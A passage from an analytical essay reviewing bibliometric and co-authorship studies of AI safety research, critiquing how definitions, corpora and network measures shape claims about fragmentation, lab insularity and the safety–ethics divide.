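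However, the search method favours this conclusion. The keywords for reward learning included "imitation learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning", terms that robotics researchers used, so the search was likely to lead to robotics. It would have missed safety papers scattered thinly through large clusters on other subjects. Toner and Acharya give the example of reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning, which may sit in a general cluster on that technique. Such papers might be the ones whose authors cared most about safety. The keywords also included nothing on testing models for dangerous capabilities and little on agent foundations beyond terms such as "corrigibility", an AI system's willingness to accept correction, so the study can't show whether researchers in either area were isolated.

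Cluster size is also a problem. The map divided about 1.9 million papers into nearly 2,000 AI clusters, an average of about 950 papers each, so a community with a few hundred papers could cite itself heavily and still be grouped into a larger neighbour's cluster. Toner and Acharya also did not report how often the eight clusters cited one another, which is the most important number for testing fragmentation. CSET rebuilt the whole map in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya published, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Each had a fairly similar replacement, so the divisions were not random, but their exact borders depended on the version of the map.

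### How the definition changes the count

Keyword searches have produced several other maps of the field. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases separately for each subfield and analysed papers from 1985 to 2019. They concluded that interpretability contributed more than any other subfield to the growth of safety research. But their search accepted any record that contained "interpretable" or "interpretability" along with "artificial intelligence". The journal with the most papers in their technical categories was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and the common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Few of the people who now try to reverse-engineer language models would consider that literature part of their field.

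Juric and colleagues' search for value alignment had the opposite fault. It required the word "ethics", so it would have missed a technical paper on learning human preferences that never used the word. They knew they had also missed unpublished work. They noted that many interesting ideas appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its research. They thought this made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. A database of published papers can't measure this harm from separation.

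The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, defined the field much more broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and annual output grew by 315% over that period. Its prominent clusters included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Many researchers in these clusters would describe their subject as ethics or security.

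In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for the exact phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" and found only 608 documents up to June 2025. This narrow search is a poor guide to who does the research, because it finds only people who use those phrases. One of the 20 most-cited articles was about estimating the state of aircraft batteries, and the institutions with at least seven documents included Google and DeepMind but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The most prolific author was Roman Yampolskiy, with 25 documents.

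Azmi and colleagues also reported that governance studies and technical studies formed separate clusters with less than 10% cross-referencing. The 10% figure is too unreliable to use as evidence about fragmentation. Their methods section describes maps of keywords and co-authors but no network of citations between papers, and they never explain how they calculated the figure. They also give the total number of citations as 3,971 in one place and 6,071 in another.

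How many papers count as safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined, as Silva and Oduro (2026) show in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research deals with racism. They had a language model classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They then compared the results with *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which had used a wider definition on many of the same papers. Of the 1,882 papers that the earlier study had called safety research, Silva and Oduro's initial screening classified only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two studies agreed far more about ethics, where the overlap was 81%.

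They were looking at the same papers, so differences in coverage can't explain the disagreement. The wider definition included robustness, uncertainty, verification and all explainability research, most of which Silva and Oduro counted as reliability. Definitions and coverage together account for most of the spread in the published totals:

| Study | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
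| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus documents containing "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 |
| Silva and Oduro | Safety papers in the main programmes of ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum posts and selected preprints | Up to early 2022 | 2,845 |
| Toner and Acharya | All papers in eight citation clusters | Up to 2021 | 15,197 |
| ETO | Articles on a broad range of safety topics | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 |

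Estimates of safety's share of AI research vary just as much, because studies also differ in what they count as AI research. Toner and Acharya put the share below 1% and ETO at 2%. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted only generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 14% of the academic papers and 20% of the corporate ones as safety and reliability research. The corporate papers were concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation.

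How a study defines the field also affects how fragmented it looks. A wide definition includes people who work on fairness, image classifiers and superintelligence, many of whom never thought of themselves as colleagues, so the field looks divided. A search for "AI safety" selects people who already share a vocabulary, which should make the field look more united than it is. Readers can learn little about the four groups from either result unless the study identifies them separately.

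### Newer maps and the four groups

Silva and Oduro's categories come much closer to the four groups than those of the 2022 maps. After the initial screening, a second model confirmed 2,182 safety papers and assigned each to one of 19 subjects. A different language model agreed with about 85% of the broader subject labels in a sample that also included ethics papers. The categories match the groups roughly as follows:

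| Group | Nearest categories | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Interpretability (761) | 761 |
| RLHF | Alignment training (398), scalable oversight (113) | 511 |
| Evaluations | Harm and trustworthiness (91), scheming and deception (14), third-party auditing (13), dangerous capabilities (11) | 129 |
| Agent foundations | Agent foundations (37) | 37 |

Alignment training covers more than RLHF, and scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that are hard to check, is closely related to RLHF but not the same. The biggest uncertainty is how to classify another 422 papers on red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Counting them as evaluations would raise that group to 551 papers, more than RLHF.

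Silva and Oduro's corpus also gives a poor view of evaluations research, because it leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are natural places to publish a test of a model. It contains 11 papers on dangerous capabilities over six years, while the *Shallow Review* inventory for 2025 listed 13 on autonomy alone. Silva and Oduro concluded that the field's peer-reviewed output contains almost nothing on the catastrophic risks its researchers discuss in public. That may be true of the main conference programmes, but it would be wrong to extend it to the field as a whole.

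Agent foundations stayed roughly the same size at these conferences from 2020 to 2025, while the total number of safety papers grew enormously. It accounted for six of 34 safety papers in 2020 (17.6%) and about eight of 1,282 in 2025 (0.6%). Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared, but its falling share does not necessarily mean that theorists left the conferences, where they had few papers even in 2020. Interpretability and the small related category of monitoring also lost share, falling together from 56% to 33%, although their output rose from about 19 papers to more than 400.

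Because Silva and Oduro chose the categories in advance, their study measures the size of each group but not the distance between groups. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) has a similar limitation. It divided 497 alignment papers into 206 technical ones and 291 that also dealt with social questions. Its topic-finding program gives more weight to words that are frequent in one abstract and rare in the others, then looks for words that tend to occur together. As with k-means, the user has to choose the number of topics. When annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a system with, they marked 69 papers as having no clear target and 62 as aiming at safety.

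The corpus behind *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* may be the best existing starting point for a map of the four groups. Its safety half has 1,780 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with a collection of peer-reviewed research, then added papers by individual researchers and preprints from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, METR, Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic. Choosing papers partly by who wrote them picks up relevant work that never uses the word "safety", but it also favours established organisations. The corpus still leaves out the forums.

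Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the safety papers into 70 kinds of remedy, including learning from human feedback, tracing the circuits inside a network, and studying the mathematical foundations of AI systems. They used these labels to compare safety with ethics and did not measure citations among the four groups. They have published the labelled data, so another team could add the reference lists and measure those citations.

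## Co-authorship and laboratory affiliation within AI safety

Anna Thieser and fellow social science PhD students mapped co-authorship in AI safety and posted the results in 2026 as *What holds AI safety together?*. Their network covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. It divides the field by type of employer, mainly universities, companies and nonprofits, rather than by research topic. It can therefore help show whether laboratories work with universities, but not whether interpretability researchers work with evaluators.

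### The 200-paper network

The team picked the papers by hand to capture the works that people in the field consider canonical. They began with landmark papers and looked for more on X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar, where they searched for prominent researchers. They then checked their list against LessWrong's "Best Of" posts on AI safety, the recommended reading of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's Harvard syllabus, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

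They drew one map of people and one of institutions. On the first, links between co-authors weigh less if their paper has many authors. On the second, two institutions that share a paper get a link with this weight:

ln(1 + a × b)

Here a and b are the numbers of authors from each institution. The link weighs 3.3 if each institution contributes five authors, but 2.3 if one contributes nine and the other contributes one. The team treats the first case as the stronger collaboration because more people on each side are in contact.

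Over 95% of authors belong to one connected component of the co-authorship network, although academic and company authors form distinct clusters within it. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness centrality, the usual measure of how much an author connects others in a network. Most of them had changed sector in mid-career, not straight after graduate school.

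The institutional map also has a giant component, which contains 95.6% of institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities ranked far above them in eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong links to other high-scoring institutions. Thieser's team concluded that the laboratories are "surprisingly insular".

That is a reasonable reading, since a paper written entirely inside Anthropic adds nothing to Anthropic's links. But institutions also score higher on this measure when they appear on papers with many partners. Suppose 30 universities contribute one author each to a survey. Each university gains 29 links of weight 0.69, for a total of 20. If weights add up across papers, a laboratory would need five joint papers with one partner, each with ten authors from each side, to gain as much. A few broad surveys could therefore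 lift dozens of universities above the laboratories.

Assortativity on the institutional map was 0.087, which is close to random mixing. The post does not define the groups used for this measure, but they are presumably types of institution. The team took the low value as a sign that collaboration between institutions holds the field together.

Laboratories could be insular despite such a low figure, because it counts only links between institutions. If a company wrote 18 of its 20 papers alone and the other two with universities, all of its links would cross sectors, which would make the field look well mixed even though the company worked mostly alone. The share of each laboratory's papers that include an outside author would be more useful, and the team could calculate it from data they already have.

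### Is AI safety a trading zone?

Thieser's team describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy without giving up their autonomy. The historian of science Peter Galison introduced the term to describe how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics worked together without sharing an outlook.

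The finding about authors with several affiliations is the main evidence for this reading, but it is partly a result of the method. Someone with one paper in the corpus always has a betweenness of zero, because their co-authors are already linked to each other. Only people with at least two papers can score above zero or change affiliation between papers. People with nonzero betweenness and people with several affiliations would therefore overlap a good deal even if changing employer did nothing to connect people.

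The reported percentages suggest that this matters a lot. A quarter of 1,815 authors is about 454, and 60% of 454 is 272, but fewer than 182 authors in total had several affiliations. These figures can be consistent if so many authors tied at zero that the 75th percentile was itself zero, which would leave at most about 300 people above it. In that case, the finding mostly compares people who wrote several of the 200 papers with people who wrote one. Comparing authors with several affiliations to others with the same number of papers would show whether changing employers makes a difference.

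Job changes are also weak evidence of exchange between institutions. The network combines 11 years of papers, so someone who wrote with Berkeley colleagues in 2017 and Anthropic colleagues in 2023 connects the two groups, even if nobody at Berkeley ever worked with anybody at Anthropic. A company that hires a professor gains knowledge and perhaps legitimacy, but the university may receive nothing in return.

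Co-authorship can't reveal flows of money or computing power, but there is other evidence about the money. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the news publication Transformer, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million since January 2024 towards groups "navigating transformative AI", including universities and nonprofits. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. This money connects institutions, but it looks more like patronage than an exchange between them, because it comes from a donor with its own priorities.

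The same article casts some doubt on the claim about autonomy. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. If outside co-authors face similar reviews, their universities are not collaborating with the labs on equal terms.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* offers a rival reading, arguing that the overlapping communities concerned with AI's existential risks form one coherent "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. A giant component fits this account just as well, since people who share values and methods would also write papers together. Choosing between the two readings would require studying what researchers in different sectors believe and how they settle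 disagreements.

The trading-zone idea is still a sensible hypothesis. Universities lack the models and computing power that companies have, but can offer students and independence that companies may want. However, any technical field with large corporate laboratories might have a similar network. Thieser acknowledged in the replies that the team needed a comparison case. The team had considered another area of computer science or blockchain mechanism design, and a reader suggested research on AI capabilities.

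### How much depends on the choice of papers

A corpus that grows outward from landmark papers will almost certainly look connected. For example, searching for a prominent researcher's other papers adds works that share at least one author with the papers already chosen. Long author lists connect still more people, because if one of a paper's 50 authors has also written another paper in the giant component, all 50 belong to it.

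Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, found nearly the opposite pattern in research on human-AI teaming, in which people and AI systems work together. They searched Scopus for variants of that phrase and found 966 publications by 2,860 authors. Only 540 authors, or 19%, were in the giant component. The rest belonged to 474 smaller groups, including 64 people with no co-authors.

| | AI safety | Human-AI teaming |
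|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose papers | By hand, from landmark papers and reading lists | By keyword |
| Papers | 200 | 966 |
| Authors | 1,815 | 2,860 |
| Authors divided by papers | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Share of authors in the giant component | Over 95% | 19% |

The safety corpus has three times as many authors per paper, so each shared author connects more people. These figures therefore don't show that AI safety is five times as united. The two selection methods also skew the results in opposite directions. A keyword search leaves out papers the same researchers wrote together on other subjects, which makes the network look more fragmented. Zhou and Karaman also point out that 99.8% of possible collaborations never happened, but two of the other networks they cite were sparser, with 0.1% of possible links, and nobody can write papers with thousands of people. A fairer comparison would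 apply the same kind of keyword search to both fields, perhaps starting with the 608 Scopus documents that Azmi and colleagues found.

One reader of *What holds AI safety together?* thought that its corpus of 200 papers was too small and listed organisations whose work might be missing. These included MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors and had contributed to about 185 papers. The reader estimated that adding the papers listed by all these organisations would bring the corpus to 400 to 500. Because fellowship programmes draw mentors from other institutions, their absence from the corpus might also explain why universities seemed so central. Another reader recommended a much larger corpus with looser standards for quality and relevance.

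The team promised to check every link and agreed that a larger corpus would be an important test. They had avoided keywords for fear of distorting a fragmented, interdisciplinary field. They also accepted that the central position of universities might be an artefact, since fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation even when they did the work elsewhere. Adding the missing papers might therefore not be enough, and could make universities look even more central if the team recorded each fellow under a university.

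A third reader proposed adding citations, noting that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had about 5,000 citing papers. Thieser replied that the team had seriously considered this but was studying collaboration rather than influence. Thieser added that citations are a more ambiguous signal than co-authorship and are hard to correct for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field.

The team said they would collect feedback for a month and then publish revised maps, but no revision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The abstract of *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper listed for an August 2026 sociology conference, appears to describe the same project. The paper combines the collaboration networks with studies of safety experiments and job advertisements. It keeps the idea of a trading zone and argues that the field's contradictions are productive, not signs of immaturity.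 The abstract contains no network figures, so it does not show whether the results hold in a larger corpus.

### Whether safety laboratories are unusually closed

Low collaboration between companies and universities is common across AI. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 127,065 preprints from arXiv's artificial intelligence category, dated 2021 to 2025. They used a language model to label each preprint as academic, industrial, mixed or unknown, based on its authors' affiliations and email addresses. They divided the actual share of mixed papers by the share that random pairing would produce.

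If the labels cover everyone, the chance that a paper with k randomly chosen authors is mixed is:

1 − pᵏ − qᵏ

The study's figures imply that about 72% of all authors are academics and 28% work in industry. If co-authors were matched at random, 41% of two-author papers and 81% of five-author papers would be mixed, with authors from both groups. Only 19% of all papers were labelled as mixed. In any given month, collaboration was typically between 0.23 and 0.37 of the expected rate, and it showed no sustained rise.

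The true figure is probably somewhat higher. Nearly a third of the papers had unknown affiliations, and the main calculation in effect treated all of them as not mixed. Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of these papers from each year and found that many were mixed, including 30% of the 2025 sample. When they reassigned the rest in the same proportions, the range rose to 0.33–0.47. They also assumed that half of each mixed paper's authors worked in industry. If the real share were a quarter, the expected rate for a five-author paper would fall from 81% to 67%, which would raise the result by roughly another fifth.

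Even the corrected figure is weaker evidence about companies than it seems, because researchers don't choose co-authors at random. Zhou and Karaman estimated that collaboration in human-AI teaming was 967 times more likely within an institution than between institutions. If someone split the world's universities into two groups at random, papers with authors from both groups would also be rarer than random pairing predicts. Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that unequal access to computing power may keep the sectors apart. That is plausible, but their index can't separate this effect from the tendency to work with colleagues.

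Nobody seems to have calculated this index for safety papers alone. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* mentions "surprisingly little co-authorship" between five companies and six American universities in generative AI research, but gives no number. It can't be calculated from the paper's totals either, because the 795 academic and 383 corporate safety papers add up to exactly the 1,178 reported overall. Either there were no joint papers, or the researchers assigned each one to a single side or counted it twice.

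Conference papers show much more collaboration. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at the three largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. It found 2,328 safety papers and searched their full text for links to safety organisations. Google DeepMind staff contributed to 107 of these papers but led only 42, so outsiders led about 60% of the 107. OpenAI staff contributed to 74 and Anthropic staff to 51.

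These numbers probably overstate outside leadership, because the classifier counted a company as the leader only if its own authors led the paper, but credited fellowship programmes even when they appeared only in the acknowledgments. The contrast with the 200-paper network probably also reflects where papers are published. Laboratories publish much of their best-known work on their own websites, often with long lists of employees as authors, and that work is likely to be included in a hand-picked canon. University researchers and students have more reason to submit to conferences, so conference papers are more likely to include them.

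Companies and universities can draw on each other's work without co-authoring papers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022 by the methods, tools and datasets they named and by the overall meaning of their texts. It found that university and company research grew more alike over time, particularly after major technical changes, and that knowledge flowed in both directions.

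The laboratories' safety research has influence outside the laboratories themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* divided each paper's citations among institutions according to their share of the authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The data omitted the InstructGPT paper's citations, about 13,000, which would have raised OpenAI's total further. The study did not separate out companies' citations of their own work, but self-citation is unlikely to explain such large totals.

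On present evidence, laboratories seem to be insular across AI research, not only in safety. Companies have strong reasons to keep work in-house. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes more than 90% of notable AI models to industry and says that developers increasingly withhold details such as training code and dataset sizes. Safety research on those models requires access to them, and employees have the most access.

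### What the companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted safety papers by topic at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted to help funders find neglected research. They searched the three companies' websites and arXiv for papers from January 2022 to July 2024, and included a paper if a company published it on its website or employed its first author. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting topic. The final count was 80 papers, after they corrected a code error that had excluded some relevant papers from an earlier version.

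The table compares these papers with the more recent conference papers. Delaney and colleagues count only companies' own work, while the conference figures include all kinds of authors.

| Group | Company papers, 2022 to July 2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Enhancing human feedback: 31 (39%) | Alignment training and scalable oversight: 621 (27%) |
| Interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability: 19 (24%) | Interpretability: 657 (28%) |
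| Evaluations | Safety evaluations: 9 (11%) | Dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception: 89 (4%) |
| Agent foundations | No separate category | Agent foundations: 27 (1%) |
| All safety papers | 80 | 2,328 |

The categories match the four groups only roughly. "Enhancing human feedback" includes RLHF, but also training on feedback from other AI systems and having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The evaluations row leaves out 286 conference papers on red-teaming. Some agent foundations work may be under "safety by design". *Discovering Agents*, one of the two company papers in that category, proposes a formal definition of an agent.

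Companies appear to focus more on human feedback than conference authors do. This fits the incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe, since training on human feedback also makes chatbots more useful to customers and less likely to embarrass their developers. They expected companies to remain less interested in designs that are safe from the start, interactions between several AI systems, and deliberately creating small examples of misaligned models to study. But with only 80 papers, reclassifying a handful would change the percentages noticeably.

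Most of the growth in safety research at these conferences has come from outside the organisations that specialise in it. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16%), though that year's figures did not yet include NeurIPS. The study estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, too few to alter the trend. A co-authorship network built around well-known organisations would leave out many of the newer researchers.

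### What company paper counts miss

Some of the missing work is public but does not meet a study's definition of a paper. In the comments on Zach Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said that the 2024 mapping had missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability research. He listed three papers and two substantial blog posts, plus two more papers that would count under a broader definition. Adding all seven would raise the interpretability total from 19 to 26 and reduce the gap with human feedback, which had 31, from 12 to five. A similar search for missing papers on human feedback might widen the gap again.

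Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. The team had counted Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of short research notes, because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but had not counted comparable DeepMind posts. Delaney did not want to judge what deserved to be called a paper, so the team used the companies' own labels. This was consistent, but it makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Stein-Perlman later compiled his own *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, partly from the same data, and warned that the spreadsheet was unreliable.

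*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open index of academic publications, and collected them from Anthropic's website instead. A study that relied on OpenAlex alone would find no safety research from Anthropic. The paper also excluded system cards, the reports that companies release with new models. These contain a lot of safety testing, so a study that excludes them will undercount evaluations.

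Work that companies never release is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't estimate how much there is. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold results that could help competitors build better models or help attackers defeat safeguards, and that sometimes researchers don't want to write a paper. They consider mechanistic interpretability relatively harmless to publish, but some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep private. Published counts may therefore overstate interpretability's share of company research.

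Publication policies also change. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back results for competitive reasons. If a company's joint papers with universities became rarer in such a period, the company might have been collaborating less or just publishing less.

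For *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 items from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 from DeepMind's publication index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the item was about safety. The safety share of Anthropic's items fell over time, which surprised him. But a reader pointed out that he had collected items only from Anthropic's main research page, and many safety posts appeared only on a separate alignment blog. Another reader argued that public data can't answer the question, because companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable. If they hide most of that work, safety will make up a much larger share of their published research than of all their research.

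Finke agreed to add the alignment blog in a second version. The posts he had missed included findings from a pilot exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for alignment problems. A count of papers from the main websites would leave out this direct collaboration between two rival laboratories.

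## The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics is the study of bias, discrimination, surveillance and other social harms of AI, mostly from systems already in use. The divide between AI ethics and AI safety is the best-measured one in this area of research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined it with several network measures and two null models, which nobody has done for the divides between the four alignment groups. The study therefore shows what a split looks like in co-authorship data. But its safety keywords include "interpretability", "human feedback", "dangerous capabilities evaluation" and "corrigibility", so it counts all four groups as AI safety.

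### What the two sides argue about

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers working on existing harms objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*.

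Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. AI ethics researchers make the distraction argument, that money, talent and attention devoted to unlikely catastrophes are not available to people whom AI already harms. The safety side's complaint, the scoping argument, is that engineers find it hard to turn demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" into changes to a model's design or training.

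The distraction argument assumes that the two fields draw on a fixed pool of resources. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the perceived conflict rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that the two fields would do better to join forces against people who want to accelerate AI. Competition for resources is more plausible inside companies. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current harms. This explains some of the resentment, though it does not prove that the cuts funded the safety research.

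Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute to a disagreement about probability. Safety researchers generally expect continued progress to eventually let people build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who holds the second view will see most work on uncontrollable agents as a waste, so more contact between the fields would not necessarily end the argument.

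### Measuring the gap

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four covered machine learning, five covered language processing, and three specialised in ethics, safety or security. The researchers drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and 11,831 papers matched at least one.

The keywords matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers, the safety list matched 91% of safety papers and the ethics list matched 80% of ethics papers, but they also matched 41% and 56% of unrelated papers, respectively. The first two figures are probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The researchers therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and decide whether safety or ethics was the main subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.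 Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

The co-authorship network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. In this network, 83.1% of links were within a group, a measure called homophily. Random mixing would have given about 51%, based on the percentages that Roytburg and Miller report for each field. Those percentages also imply an assortativity of 0.66, where 0 is random mixing. By this measure, safety and ethics researchers collaborate within their own group slightly more than American college football teams play within their own conference (0.59).

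The distances between people suggest a weaker division. Roytburg and Miller calculated what share of all possible pairs of authors a chain of co-authors would connect within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Randomly shuffling the labels put 21.5% of cross-group pairs within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% in the actual network. The difference is statistically significant, so the divide does lengthen paths between the fields. But within five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to reach a given safety researcher than a given fellow ethics researcher. Within seven steps, the share of cross-group pairs connected is only one percentage point below the average for same-field pairs, and that gap is not significant.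 Ethics researchers are nearly as far from each other as they are from safety researchers, which would be unexpected if the fields were two close-knit camps.

### The authors who belong to both sides

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. Papers with only safety keywords scored 1 and counted as pure safety, papers with only ethics keywords scored 0 and counted as pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. They then combined the scores of each author's papers to label the author.

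| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Mixed authors, who have written at least one mixed paper or one pure paper of each kind, are the largest group in the network. If authors chose their subjects at random, about 59% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher for those with more papers. The actual figure is 51%, so researchers do specialise, but many have published on both sides.

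Some papers probably match both keyword lists by accident. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper about testing a hiring algorithm for gender bias could match both. An abstract that mentions "AI transparency" could too, because that phrase is a safety keyword and "transparency" alone is an ethics keyword.

It is unclear how Roytburg and Miller counted mixed authors when they calculated the 83.1% figure. They describe it as the share of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But under their labels, pure safety authors have written only pure safety papers and pure ethics authors only pure ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. Leaving out mixed authors would therefore have made homophily 100%. Mixed authors can't have been a third group either, because the overall, safety and ethics percentages are consistent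 with each other only if the network has two groups.

The researchers probably assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards. Someone with six safety keywords and five ethics keywords would count as a safety researcher, and a paper they wrote with another safety researcher would count as collaboration within safety. If so, 83.1% of links join people who lean the same way, a much weaker finding than the abstract suggests. Co-authors' labels also rest partly on the same evidence, which raises the figure further.

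A better test would be to relabel the papers by main subject, keep mixed authors as a third group, and report how often each group writes with each of the others. This is possible because the language model was already prompted to classify each paper as safety or ethics, and Roytburg and Miller have since published their data.

The researchers also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Homophily in this network was only 71.2%, which implies an assortativity of 0.40. More than half the links involving a safety paper (53.5%) led to an ethics paper. Roytburg and Miller conclude that a small number of bridging authors make the literature look more integrated than the researchers themselves are. That may be true, since prolific authors have a large effect on such a network. For example, someone with five safety papers and five ethics papers adds 25 links between the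 fields and 20 within them. But the result is also consistent with many people working on both subjects, each time with different colleagues.

### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller found that the top 5% of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Their abstract mistakenly attributes more than 85% of the connections between the two fields to "just 5% of papers" rather than authors, and the version published in July 2026 still has the error.

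They conclude that communication between the fields depends on a small elite and would collapse without it. The null models give much less support to this than the headline numbers do:

| Share of cross-group paths through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 authors with the most links | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
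| Top 5%, after removing 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled among researchers, the top 1%, about 46 people, still carry 52.9% of the paths between the resulting groups. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network's hubs, who would connect almost any two sets of researchers. With the real labels, the share is about five percentage points higher for the top 1% and less than two points higher for the top 5%. Both differences are statistically significant, but neither is large.

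Rewiring the network while preserving only each author's number of links gives 38.3% for the top 1%, so prolific collaboration alone explains well over half of the concentration. Much of the rest presumably comes from how research teams overlap.

The evidence that the connection is fragile is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller point out that the share of paths through the top 1% fell to 0.0% after they removed the 100 best-connected authors. It also fell to 0.0% in both null models, probably because they had removed the people whose paths they were counting. They write that connectivity declined much faster in the real network than in the null models, but the share of paths through the top 5% fell less there than in either null model. Removing 200 authors cut it by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

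A falling share may only mean that the remaining paths run through other people, as they would in a robust network. To show that the network is fragile, the researchers would need to report how many safety and ethics researchers lose all connection to each other after the removals.

Removing 400 well-connected authors, almost 9% of the network, made the two sides more separate, raising homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. These authors evidently connect with the other side more often than others do, so they matter as bridges even if they are not the only link between the fields.

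### Similar topics, separate teams

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compared the topics of its 1,780 safety papers with those of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model called SentenceBERT to measure how similar the titles and abstracts were in every pair of safety and ethics papers from the same year.

The two literatures grew more alike over time. The researchers also compared each field's papers with the other field's overall average, and found that safety papers moved towards the ethics average but ethics papers did not move similarly towards the safety average.

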